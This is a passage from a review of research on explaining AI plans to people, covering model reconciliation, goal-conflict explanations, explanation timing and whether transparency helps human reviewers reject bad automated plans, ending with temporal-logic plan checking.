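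A robot that accurately reports what is in its model can still make a bad plan look good. If its map wrongly shows rubble in the north corridor, it will report the rubble, and the sender will also think the south route is optimal. The robot can always find a complete explanation for a plan that is optimal in its own model, because in the worst case it can tell the sender everything in that model. Its ability to give a convincing explanation is therefore no evidence that the model is right.

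*A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) notes that the original framework treats the person as a passive observer trying to make sense of the agent's decisions. The paper's broader version separates the true task from what the person and the AI system each believe about it, so either can be wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues also acknowledged in 2017 that a person might respond to an explanation by disputing the robot's model instead of correcting their own.

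A person can dispute a fact only if they have been told it. Suppose someone has cancelled the lift reservation, and the sender knows this but the robot doesn't. The minimally complete explanation includes only the rubble and the locked door. Both facts are true, and the sender approves the 9-minute route. The monotonic explanation also includes the lift's reservation until noon, so the sender can reply that it was cancelled. The robot could then take the lift and arrive in 7 minutes.

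## Does a back-and-forth with the planner improve people's understanding and results?

The sender who has heard that the lift reservation was cancelled wants to correct the robot's facts. But someone can accept every fact and still object to a plan because it isn't what they want. They might rather have the package arrive later than have it cross a rough floor, or realise only when they see the plan that they need the package before a meeting. People often don't know which goals they would give up until they see what each one rules out.

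Eifler and Hoffmann's *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) describes their web tool, which follows a 2012 proposal to treat planning as an iterative process. The person selects the goals the plan must achieve, and the planner either produces a plan or reports that none exists. The person can then ask why a goal is missing, change the selection and try again. Goals can include conditions on how the plan unfolds, such as "the same truck carries both packages" or "the red truck never uses this road".

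The tool keeps the starting state and the available actions fixed, so the sender could add a deadline or drop a stop but couldn't tell the planner about the cancelled reservation.

### Conflicts and corrections

Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Cooking and the match both happen in the evening, so the parent can't do both. The set {cooking, match} is a minimal unsolvable subset, or conflict. A minimal correction set, or correction, is a set of goals that the parent could give up to make the rest possible, with nothing given up needlessly. If *G* is the full set of goals:

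*C* is a conflict if no plan achieves all of *C*, but every smaller selection from *C* has a plan

*R* is a correction if *G* \ *R* has a plan, but giving up only part of *R* would not be enough

The parent has two possible corrections, {cooking} and {match}. (The paper also prints these two sets as the conflict, which is a slip, because the parent can do either activity alone.)

A conflict can involve more than two goals. Suppose the parent also wants to help with homework, and has time for any two of shopping, homework and the match, but not all three. There are now two conflicts, {cooking, match} and {shopping, homework, match}. A correction has to remove at least one goal from each conflict. Giving up the match resolves both. To keep the match, the parent has to give up cooking and either shopping or homework.

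The software can answer several kinds of question from these sets. Suppose the current plan includes shopping, homework and cooking, but not the match:

| Question | How the software finds the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why isn't the match in the plan? | Take each conflict made up of the match and goals already in the plan, and remove the match from it | It clashes with cooking, and also with shopping and homework together |
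| What if I insist on the match? | The same sets | You could no longer cook, or do both shopping and homework |
| Can I add the match? | The same sets; if there are none, the answer is yes | No, not without giving something up |
| How can I fit in the match? | Take the corrections that keep the match, ignoring goals that the plan already lacks | Give up cooking and either shopping or homework |

The "how" answer shows that the match clashes with the plan in two separate ways, which is easy to miss in the "why" answer. A parent who cancelled only dinner would still have no time for the match.

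Sometimes the answer is that the person can add the missing goal without giving up any of the selected goals, because the planner tries to achieve only those and may leave out others that would have fitted. If the selection is impossible, the person can ask why, and the software lists the conflicts within it. They can also ask how to fix it, and the software gives the corrections. Fouilhé and colleagues collected these types of question by interviewing people at a manufacturing company who were going to use a planning system. Earlier versions of the method had concentrated on "why not" questions.

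If {cooking, match} is a conflict, no possible plan includes both. Contrastive replanning produces only one alternative, which may be a poor one. However, a conflict doesn't explain why the goals clash. A parent can see that two activities overlap in the evening, but someone planning for a Mars rover might not know whether the problem is battery power, storage or the time of a radio link.

The number of conflicts can also grow exponentially with the number of goals, so the software may have to select which ones to show. *RADAR-X* (2020) applies a similar method to alternative plans that people propose. If some of the actions they want can't be combined, the interface shows each conflicting set and prompts them to choose the action they prefer. It can also offer the combinations that work.

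### Conflict explanations compared with none

A conversation with a planner could make people more satisfied, help them answer questions about the plan, improve their results on the task, or prepare them for later plans. Most trials have measured satisfaction and results.

Eifler and Hoffmann first ran a pilot with six planning researchers from their own group, who had to choose among deliveries and conditions worth up to 14 points. The three who could ask questions all reached 9 points, after an average of 6.3 rounds. The other three averaged 7.3 points, or 8.5 without one person who gave up early. Six people who already knew the method are too few to show much, but the pilot did reveal a missing feature. Almost everyone began by selecting an impossible combination, and the tool couldn't yet explain why it was impossible.

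Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, ran a much larger trial with people recruited online. There were three tasks:

| Task | Goals and conditions | Conflicts | Main source of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent's afternoon | 13 | 25 | Opening and pick-up times |
| Package transport | 15 | 37 | Fuel |
| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | Energy, storage and time |

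Each task had 50 runs by people who could ask questions and 50 by people who couldn't. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and participants had up to 30 minutes to find a plan with as many points as possible. They earned £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50 for a high score.

In the parent's afternoon task, people with explanations scored significantly higher throughout. In the transport task, the two groups progressed at a similar rate at first, but the group with explanations was significantly ahead from 15 minutes on. In the rover task, the group with explanations had a slightly higher average throughout, but the difference was never significant and had almost disappeared by the end (p = 0.88).

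Experience with the tool may have been part of the reason. Many participants had already done one of the other tasks, and among people with explanations in the rover task, those who had used the tool before tended to score higher than newcomers. Another possible reason is that the rover task had more conflicts between just two goals. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, an earlier version of the study by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, says that such pairs are easy to spot and remember, so people may have needed less help with them.

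The results have two weaknesses. The researchers removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question, but they couldn't do the same in the other group, where nobody could ask. Those who remained in the explanation group may have been more engaged, which would make explanations look more useful than they were. The researchers also inferred better understanding from the higher scores, but someone could score highly by following the answers one at a time, without understanding overall which goals clash.

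Participants rated the helpfulness of the explanations at about 6 out of 7 in all three tasks. The ratings were as high in the rover task, where there was no clear gain in points, as in the parent's afternoon task, where there was a clear gain. So these ratings can't be used to measure results.

Some people who received no explanations were asked what they would have liked to know. About 16 per cent of the answers concerned dependencies between goals, and 14 per cent concerned the rules of the task, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. A list of conflicts shows the dependencies but doesn't explain the rules.

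The points stood in for preferences that participants didn't have. As the researchers acknowledge, once every goal has a fixed value, existing algorithms can find the best plan without a person. The method is meant for people who are still deciding what matters to them. An explanation might change their minds about a goal, but a trial with fixed points can't detect that.

### Conversation compared with fixed questions

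Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether people do better when they can ask questions in their own words. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, translated each question into one of the types above. Conventional software computed the answer, and the model rephrased it in ordinary language. People could also ask follow-up questions. The comparison group chose questions from a fixed list and received answers from simple templates.

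The trial had 131 participants without special expertise, of whom 66 used the conversation and 65 used the templates. They practised on a task with eight goals and two conflicts, then had 15 minutes for a task about a family's day, with 19 goals and 224 conflicts. The 19 goals were worth 37 points in total, but the best possible plan was worth 27. To reach it, participants had to give up six goals, including one of the most valuable, the parent's drink with friends.

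| | Conversation | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants who reached 27 | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not significant. The conversation group tended to reach higher scores in the early rounds, but this wasn't significant either. The researchers also found no significant difference when they compared scores by time instead of rounds.

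The conversation group asked half as many questions as the template group, but this doesn't mean they needed less information, because one question could lead to several queries. For example, "Can I add any other goals?" made the software check every missing goal. The conversation group's 11.4 questions led to an average of 41.7 queries. They therefore got answers to more queries than the template group, but their scores were almost the same.

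Participants did feel that the conversation helped them more. Its average ratings were higher on every questionnaire item, and significantly higher on whether the explanations helped people improve their plans and made the task less difficult.

In the conversation group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33), but the number of questions accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. The template group showed no significant relationship (r = −0.16). Questions may be more useful in conversation, or the people who asked more of them may have been more motivated. The researchers didn't control how many questions anyone asked, so the trial can't separate these explanations.

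The conversations were mostly short, with a median of two turns (one question and one reply) and an average of 4.3. Fouilhé and colleagues reasonably take the longer conversations as evidence that people need to be able to follow up, but half of the conversations would have been possible in a system that didn't allow follow-up questions.

#### Suggested questions

In an earlier pilot, people had struggled to think of questions and had asked only a narrow range. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore added a language-model agent that suggested one to three questions in each round, which participants could select with a click. Suggestions made up 61.7 per cent of the 1,679 questions the researchers collected. (That total is about twice what 66 people asking 11.4 questions each would produce, so it probably includes the practice task.)

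The suggestions also affected what people asked. "Can I?" was by far the most common type of question in the conversation group, and the researchers think this is because the software often suggested asking whether any other goals would fit. That question is sensible for someone trying to collect points, but someone who relies on suggestions to check a plan will mostly examine what the software brings up, and may never ask about a problem the suggestions don't cover.

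#### What the trial left out

The researchers checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that the language model had correctly identified both the type and the goal in 91. Most of the failures led to an unnecessary request for clarification, or to an answer without the calculation it needed. The underlying calculation was exact, but participants read the model's summaries of the conflicts, which the researchers didn't check for accuracy.

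Participants also never saw the plans, only which goals each plan achieved. They could learn that the match clashed with dinner, but couldn't inspect the schedule and notice that, say, nobody had collected a child from the gymnasium. The trial therefore tested how people choose goals, and provides little evidence about how well they review the steps of a plan.

The study had no group without explanations, because the researchers relied on the 2022 trial by Eifler and colleagues for that comparison. But that trial found no significant benefit in its most conflict-heavy task, the rover, which had 102 conflicts, and the new task had 224. Neither kind of explanation may have helped much with the family's day. The researchers also excluded people who never used the explanations, and they tested everyone on only one task.

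### Explanations in stages

A planner can also explain its plan a piece at a time, without waiting for questions. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) builds on model reconciliation, but its robot gives each fact shortly before the step that depends on it. For example, a voice assistant could mention that there are no coffee beans when it suggests instant coffee, and mention the broken car only when it is time to call a taxi.

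A later fact can make an earlier step look wrong. One version of the method chooses facts so that all the steps so far still make sense. A second considers only the next step, on the assumption that busy people don't reconsider earlier ones. A third accepts any plan that is equally good in the person's mental model, so it often needs fewer facts.

The researchers tested these versions on people who supervised a simulated Mars rover while solving spatial puzzles. The instructions left out several facts, such as the rover's limited storage and the need to calibrate its camera. The rover carried out 30 actions, including two random ones the researchers had inserted, and participants marked each action as questionable or not.

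| Explanation | Average number of actions questioned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 7.3 | 80% |
| In pieces at random times | 8.8 | 75% |
| In pieces before the relevant steps, three versions | 4.9 to 5.3 | 85 to 87% |

Participants also reported a lower workload when the facts came before the relevant steps, based on a standard NASA questionnaire that covers mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Splitting the explanation at random made people less accurate than giving it all at once, so timing seems to matter more than the size of the pieces.

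But the researchers kept only the 94 people out of 150 who had marked both random actions. Everyone in the table had therefore caught the two bad steps, so the differences in accuracy come from good steps that people wrongly questioned. Well-timed explanations reduced these false alarms, but there is no sign that they helped more people find the bad steps, because all five groups shrank by about the same amount, from 30 people to between 18 and 20.

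An explanation during the task also comes too late for someone who has to approve the whole plan in advance. Presenting the facts in a good order can help in both situations. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a friend who says that the car is ready and the rain will soon stop, and only then mentions that the shops are closed. By then the listener has been planning a shopping trip and has to start again.

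The researchers asked people to explain a situation one fact at a time, then used a learning method to find a scoring rule that would account for the order each person chose. The resulting rule gave a lot of weight to how much each new fact changed the listener's expected plan. The researchers then tested the learned order on new participants, who had to escape from a damaged nuclear plant as they heard which locations were dangerous.

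| Order of the facts | Participants who found the correct plan | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from people | 26 of 27 | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 | 52.5 |
| By distance from the start | 8 of 12 | 58.4 |

The reduction in workload was statistically significant. The evidence on performance is weaker. A difference between 26 out of 27 and 41 out of 48 could easily arise by chance, and only 12 people received the facts ordered by distance. The researchers analyzed only 87 of 163 responses, excluding people who failed a basic check or took more than four minutes. If some of the slower people were struggling with a confusing order, excluding them would hide part of the effect.

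A third method starts with a general fact and adds details only where the person needs them. In *Are We On The Same Page?* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2020), a robot guiding someone out of a building might first say that the power is out, which explains both a locked door and a broken lift. This method averaged 4.3 explanations per scenario, compared with about nine for each of the two earlier methods.

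Participants in that study questioned an average of 3.2 out of 36 actions, compared with 4.7 when the facts came during the task and 7.2 when they came in the learned order. The correct number was three, but the averages don't show whether people questioned the right three, and the study used only 54 responses. The paper also reports an accuracy of 94.4 per cent, which it describes as the share of people's responses that its method matched. This doesn't measure how often people were right.

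### Testing what people understood

None of these studies asked people questions about the plan to test their understanding. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested understanding this way, but the task was to find out why a household robot had lost its internet connection, and there was no plan to check.

In their method, the person can ask for a reason or raise an objection, and the system replies with a supporting argument or a counterargument. The exchange ends when the person has nothing more to ask. The person needs to understand why the system reached its conclusion but doesn't have to agree with it. The system doesn't need a model of the person's beliefs beforehand, which removes one of the main assumptions of model reconciliation. But the exchange changes only the person's understanding of the system's reasoning.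 If the sender objected that someone had cancelled the lift reservation, the robot could use this method to reply, but not to correct its own records.

The researchers gave 49 people a single explanation and let another 48 ask as many questions as they liked from a set of four. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions about the problem.

| Group | People | Correct answers, out of 4 | Satisfaction, out of 5 |
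|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, all participants | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, more than one question asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

This difference is much larger than in any of the planning trials, but the dialogue group could get more information. With four options per question, random guessing would give an average of 1, so a score of 0.30 suggests that the single explanation left out much of what the test covered. It would be fairer to compare the dialogue group with a group given the same information in one long text. People also chose how many questions to ask, so the last two rows may partly reflect how interested they were.

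The studies therefore measured quite different kinds of improvement:

| Study | Satisfaction or perceived help | Understanding tested by questions | Task results | Learning carried over to new plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eifler and colleagues | Yes | No | Points | Not directly |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Yes | No | Points | No |
| Zakershahrak and colleagues, 2019 | Workload | No | Actions judged correctly | No |
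| Zakershahrak and colleagues, 2020 | Workload | No | Correct escape plans | No |
| Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama | Workload | No | Actions questioned | No |
| Vasileiou and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Researchers could test whether learning carries over by letting one group use explanations on several plans, then removing them and giving everyone a new plan. The closest evidence comes from people who returned for Eifler and colleagues' rover task. Those with explanations tended to do better than newcomers, but they still had the explanations and had practised using the tool. The people who returned may also have been the keener ones. Among returning participants, those with explanations scored higher on average than those without, but the difference wasn't significant.

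Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama write about transferring learning to new scenarios, but they mean what the robot has learned about people's preferences. Whether people get better at understanding new plans matters most for those who review plans every day, because they can't hold a long conversation about each one.

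## Do explanations help people tell good plans from bad ones?

Someone who reviews plans has to approve the good ones and reject the bad ones. If an explanation only makes them more willing to approve plans, they will accept more good plans but also more bad ones. A study therefore needs to include both kinds of plans and count the results for each separately.

### Scoring a checker

Suppose a person reviews 100 plans, of which 20 are bad. If they approve everything, they are right 80 per cent of the time and catch nothing. Two more careful people might do as follows:

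| Checker | Good plans accepted, out of 80 | Bad plans rejected, out of 20 | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Trusting | 76 | 8 | 84% |
| Wary | 68 | 16 | 84% |

Accepting a bad plan is overreliance, and refusing a good one is underreliance. The trusting and wary checkers have the same overall score, but the trusting one accepts 12 bad plans and the wary one only four. If accepting a bad plan does ten times as much damage as refusing a good one, the trusting checker's mistakes do more than twice as much damage as the wary checker's.

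Psychologists also separate how well people judge from how readily they say yes. Sensitivity is how well someone distinguishes good plans from bad ones, and bias is how inclined they are to accept plans of either kind. If *H* is the share of good plans they accept and *F* is the share of bad plans they accept:

sensitivity *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

bias *c* = −½ (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A checker who accepts good and bad plans at the same rate has a sensitivity of 0. A negative bias, *c*, means the checker leans towards accepting. The trusting checker has a sensitivity of 1.39 and a bias of −0.95, and the wary one has a sensitivity of 1.88 and a bias of −0.10. If the wary checker became lenient enough to accept 95 per cent of the good plans, with the same sensitivity, they would reject only about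 12 of the 20 bad ones.

### Levels of transparency

Much of the evidence comes from military research, in which a program recommends plans to a person in charge of several unmanned vehicles. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model with three levels of transparency for such programs:

| Level | What the person sees | In the delivery example |
|---|---|---|
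| 1 | The agent's goal and the actions it proposes | "I'm taking the package to the office by the south corridor." |
| 2 | Its reasoning | "There is rubble in the north corridor and the middle door is locked." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is | "I should arrive in 9 minutes, but I don't know how busy the corridor is." |

Experiments usually add the levels together, so people at level 3 also see the first two.

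Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested all three levels of transparency in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. For each mission, an agent offered participants a first-choice plan and a backup. Everyone completed eight missions at each level, and in three of the eight, outside information, such as intelligence reports or what the commander wanted, made the agent's first choice wrong. Performance and trust increased with the level of transparency, while workload and response time did not. This was encouraging because in earlier studies transparency had helped people but slowed them down and added to their workload.

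People can perform better overall by accepting more good plans, rejecting more bad ones, or both. Later experiments with a similar task show how much it matters which of these happens.

### More good plans accepted, but no more bad ones caught

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments in which people choose between two vehicles for a mission. The vehicles differ in travel time, fuel use and how easily others can detect them, and each factor has a weight, such as 45, 45 and 10 per cent. Storms and other conditions along a route change the vehicles' scores. A program called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A, and the participant either accepts it or chooses the other, Plan B. Every decision has a correct answer, but it is much simpler than approving a long sequence of actions.

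With low transparency, people see how much weight the program gives each score. With high transparency, they also see which vehicle it rates better on each score and a graph of its calculations. The program's mistakes show up in the graph. If it misses a storm, the graph lacks the storm's symbol. If it adds 10 minutes for a delay that should add 14, the graph shows 10 while the map shows 14.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students completed 100 missions at each level, and the program recommended the wrong vehicle in 25 of every 100. About half of the students also saw how confident the program was. The other 64 had these results:

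| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Bad plans rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Bias | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Trust, out of 5 | 2.29 | 2.58 |

For every 100 missions, high transparency led people to accept four or five more good plans and reject 0.25 more bad ones. They still accepted about seven of the 25 bad plans.

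People's sensitivity rose, meaning they got better at telling good plans from bad ones, but they also became more inclined to agree. For the bad plans these two changes cancelled each other out, so people caught hardly any more of them. By the formulas above, the same gain in sensitivity with no change in bias would have raised correct rejections by about 6 percentage points.

These students had also completed 20 practice missions without advice, and they chose the right vehicle in 84 per cent of them. With advice, they were right about 82 per cent of the time when transparency was low and about 86 per cent when it was high. The practice missions are only a rough comparison, but the advice may have helped only when students could see the reasoning behind it.

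*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments from this series, including two new ones. High transparency increased correct acceptances, sensitivity, speed and trust, and reduced workload. It did not increase correct rejections, and it made people more inclined to agree with the program. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with more transparency rejected fewer of the bad plans and had lower sensitivity.

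The program's track record also matters. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people a program that was right in either 65 or 90 per cent of missions. With medium transparency, which showed the program's scores but not how it had calculated them, people made less use of good advice when it came from the less reliable program. High transparency removed this difference, but people still rejected fewer of the bad plans from the more reliable program (65 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the less reliable one). The figure for the more reliable program is based on few cases, because it made errors in only 12 of its 120 missions, and some of those errors were harmless.

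### Attempts to make people catch more

The same researchers tried several ways to help people spot bad advice, including showing how confident the program was. In the 2024 study, half of the recommendations were labelled "highly confident", and 90 per cent of those were right, while the other half were labelled "somewhat confident", and 60 per cent of those were right.

| Program's stated confidence | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | Sensitivity | Bias |
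|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | −0.23 |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | −0.53 |

People responded to the confidence ratings by agreeing with the program more or less often, but the students who saw the ratings did no better overall than those who didn't. People caught fewer of the most dangerous errors, the few that the program made with high confidence.

Tatasciore and colleagues instead let people decide when to see the full reasoning. They expected people who asked for the information to study it more closely. But participants asked for it in only 41 per cent of missions, although there was no penalty for asking, and 21 of the 88 people in the second experiment never asked. Having the choice didn't improve their decisions. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) tested feedback meant to correct people's level of trust and found that it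 didn't improve accuracy, either alone or combined with greater transparency.

Raising the stakes had mixed results. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people checked more and rejected more of the bad advice in high-risk missions. When Tatasciore and colleagues also cut bonuses more for mistakes in high-risk missions, they found no such effect.

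*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) also had 142 students choose vehicles, with and without a program's recommendation. Those who saw the program's calculations had to say whether these were accurate, and they were worse at noticing inaccurate ones when the program also recommended a vehicle. However, participants chose the right vehicle more often with a recommendation than without one, and seeing the calculations significantly improved their choices only when they also had a recommendation. So hiding the recommendation might make reviewers more attentive, but they would lose useful advice.

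### When people accept too little

More acceptance is an improvement if people have been refusing good advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) studied a program that recommends how to steer a ship to avoid a collision. In an earlier experiment, people had followed its advice only 71 per cent of the time, although it was right 87 per cent of the time. The researchers then made the program take the rules of navigation into account and told participants that it did. People followed the advice more often and steered more safely. This result came from comparing separate experiments, and the program had also changed, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. In a second experiment, confidence ratings again had no benefit.

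Reviews disagree about whether transparency helps. Pharmer and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation, but also made them depend on it more. In a separate meta-analysis of ten studies, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. The reviews may disagree partly because researchers have used "transparency" to mean raw data, confidence ratings and descriptions of how a program works. An average across all of these is weak evidence about any one of them, and overall accuracy can improve even if people get no better at catching bad advice.

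The vehicle experiments also used novices, mostly students. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that studies of experts doing more realistic tasks, such as running a nuclear power plant or navigating a ship, have generally found that transparency improves performance. Experts may know better where to look for a mistake.

### Contrastive explanations and trust

Contrastive explanations give people less information, unlike the vehicle experiments, which gave them more. Winikoff compared contrastive explanations with full explanations, which list all the beliefs, goals and preferences that led an agent to act. For example, if a robot making pancakes mixes the ingredients by hand, the full explanation is that it wants to make pancake mix, wants to make pancakes and doesn't have a mixer. The contrastive explanation is only that it doesn't have a mixer.

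In a test on 1,000 randomly generated agents, the length of contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant as full explanations grew beyond ten reasons. Winikoff then showed people six scenarios, three with the pancake robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations, and a third received none. The analysis covered 104 of the 161 respondents and excluded those who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

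People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations. The median trust rating was 3.5 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with about 3 for each with full explanations. The other benefits were less consistent. People rated their own understanding significantly higher in only one of the six scenarios. Six tests would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time even if contrastive explanations made no difference. In two scenarios, people were more confident that the system had done the right thing. When Winikoff asked which explanation they preferred, they chose the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others.

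Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people given no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people given a full one. Winikoff suggests that overly long or complex explanations may reduce trust.

The trial did not test whether people could detect faults. The robot and the drone acted sensibly in every scenario, so someone who approved everything would have had a perfect score. The 2018 study of map corrections had much the same weakness. The extra trust was justified here, but an explanation that made people trust everything would have had the same effect. The people who were less confident after a full explanation might have been confused or thinking harder. The trial would have needed some bad plans to distinguish these possibilities, and researchers studying language-model agents have since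 planted errors in plans for this purpose.

The materials do seem to contain one accidental fault. In the last two scenarios, the drone has agreed to deliver supplies, but its full explanation gives its task as guiding a responder. The contrastive explanation doesn't mention the task, so it leaves out the mistake too, much as the shortest explanation of the southern route left out the lift reservation.

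The nearest evidence on faults comes from a 2021 study of automated driving by Omeiza and colleagues, which Winikoff cites. Compared with ordinary "why" explanations, contrastive ones did not significantly improve people's understanding, but they made people better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. People made those judgements after something had gone wrong, whereas a reviewer has to recognise the problem beforehand.

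### The cost of checking

Researchers disagree about why seeing a program's reasoning doesn't always help people catch more of its mistakes. A long-standing answer is automation bias, in which people follow the recommendation instead of examining the evidence. If so, a detailed explanation might just make following it seem safer.

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) put more of the blame on the explanations. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the person verify the answer, which a description of the program's reasoning often doesn't do. They also think that in many tasks the answer is hard to verify whatever the explanation.

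Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), add that people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain. In five studies, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with a simulated AI's help. How much they overrelied on it depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money they could earn. Explanations could reduce overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone but the explanation was easy to check.

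A simple version of this reasoning is that a check is worth making if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that the plan is bad, *r* is the chance that the check will reveal it, *L* is the loss this would prevent and *k* is the cost of checking. Suppose one delivery plan in five is bad, a bad plan wastes 15 minutes and a check finds 80 per cent of faults. Checking saves an average of 0.2 × 0.8 × 15 = 2.4 minutes, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. If only one plan in 20 is bad, it saves just 0.6 minutes, and a sensible person might stop checking. An explanation can lower *k* or raise *r*. But it can also persuade people that *p* is low, and then they will check less.

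Some of the vehicle results fit this account. Participants asked for the full reasoning more often in missions they had rated as difficult, and people given high transparency caught fewer bad plans from the more reliable program. The effect of higher stakes also fits, but it appeared in one experiment and not in another.

The main result is harder to explain. The high-transparency display showed the program's mistakes on the screen, which should have made them easier to find, yet people found no more of them. They may have used the saved effort to work faster. In the 2023 study by Gegoff and colleagues, correct decisions took 13.5 seconds with high transparency and 18.0 with medium, and in the 2023 study of decision risk, people checked the advice less when transparency was higher.

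The display may also have made it much easier to agree with the program than to notice its mistakes. The program put a green outline around the better vehicle's bar on each graph, so the quickest way to check Plan A was to look at the outlines. But these came from the same calculation as the recommendation and could be wrong for the same reason. To find an overlooked storm, a person had to go back to the map and notice that the graph had left something out. They then had to work out whether the omission mattered, because the researchers had included harmless errors to stop people from rejecting a plan as soon as they saw any mistake. Gegoff and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether people ignored the extra information or looked at it without understanding it, and they suggest using eye tracking to find out.

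This might also help explain why Mercado and colleagues' results were so positive. Their agent's mistakes came from outside information, such as the commander's wishes. Someone who knows what the commander wants can compare it with the agent's reasons, which takes less work than checking a calculation.

Practice could also make plans easier to check. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) discusses a meta-analysis in which people working with AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the person or the AI working alone. It argues that this result looks so bleak because researchers have paid too little attention to how people learn. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, high transparency made no difference to sensitivity in the first 50 missions, but in the last 50, people with high transparency did significantly better than those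 with low transparency. They still showed no clear gain in correct rejections. Participants also learned the right answer after every mission, whereas a person who refuses a real plan may never find out whether it would have worked.

### What a person can check in a plan

The delivery example shows how much explanations of plans differ in this respect:

| Explanation | What the sender can check | A fault it could reveal |
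|---|---|---|
| "I'm going south to reach the office." | The destination | Someone entered the wrong destination |
| "There is rubble in the north corridor." | The corridor, if there is a camera or someone nearby | The robot's map is wrong |
| "The lift is reserved until noon." | Their own knowledge of the reservation | Someone has cancelled it |
| "South takes 9 minutes and north takes 12." | Little, without knowing where the times come from | A time that is obviously wrong |
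| "There is no faster route." | Very little, without searching for one | None, unless the sender already knows a faster route |
| "I am 90 per cent confident." | Nothing about this particular plan | None |

The theory predicts that the first three would help people reject bad plans more than the last three. None of the experiments described here compares such explanations on the same set of good and bad plans, so this remains a prediction. The confidence ratings are the best-tested case, and their results match the prediction.

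An explanation's usefulness also depends on whether the person can check it. A sender standing at the north corridor can check for rubble in a second, but one in another city can only decide whether to believe the robot. Checking also takes time. If a plan has 50 steps and each explanation takes 20 seconds to check, checking the whole plan takes nearly 17 minutes, and a reviewer with several plans to approve will probably check only a few steps.

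Even a careful check can miss the part of the plan that is wrong. For example, a person may correctly confirm that the rubble is there but miss that the laboratory glass could break on the rough floor.

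## Can people check a plan against formal rules, or leave that to software?

A person who checks every plan for faults will sometimes miss one. They could instead write the requirements once, as exact rules, and have software test each plan against them. Two such rules might be that the robot must never enter the laboratory and that it must reach the office before noon. A goal that describes only the final state can't express these rules, because they concern what happens on the way.

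Temporal logic can. It adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G *x* (always) | *x* holds at every moment |
| F *x* (eventually) | *x* holds at least once, now or later |
| X *x* (next) | *x* holds at the next step |
| *x* U *y* (until) | *y* holds at some point, and *x* holds up to then |

Linear temporal logic (LTL) puts moments in order but has no clock. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits. If the robot sets out at 11:00 and the software counts in minutes, the sender's rules are

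G (not in the laboratory)

F[0, 59] (at the office)

where the numbers mean "at some point from minute 0 to minute 59".

The software tests a plan by working out the state at each minute. A plan breaks the first rule if the robot is in the laboratory in any state, and it meets the second if the robot is at the office in at least one state by minute 59. Suppose none of the routes passes through the laboratory, so every plan meets the first rule. Taking the southern route also meets the second, because the robot reaches the office at minute 9. Waiting for the lift breaks the second rule because the robot arrives at minute 67, although it is still a valid plan for delivering the package.

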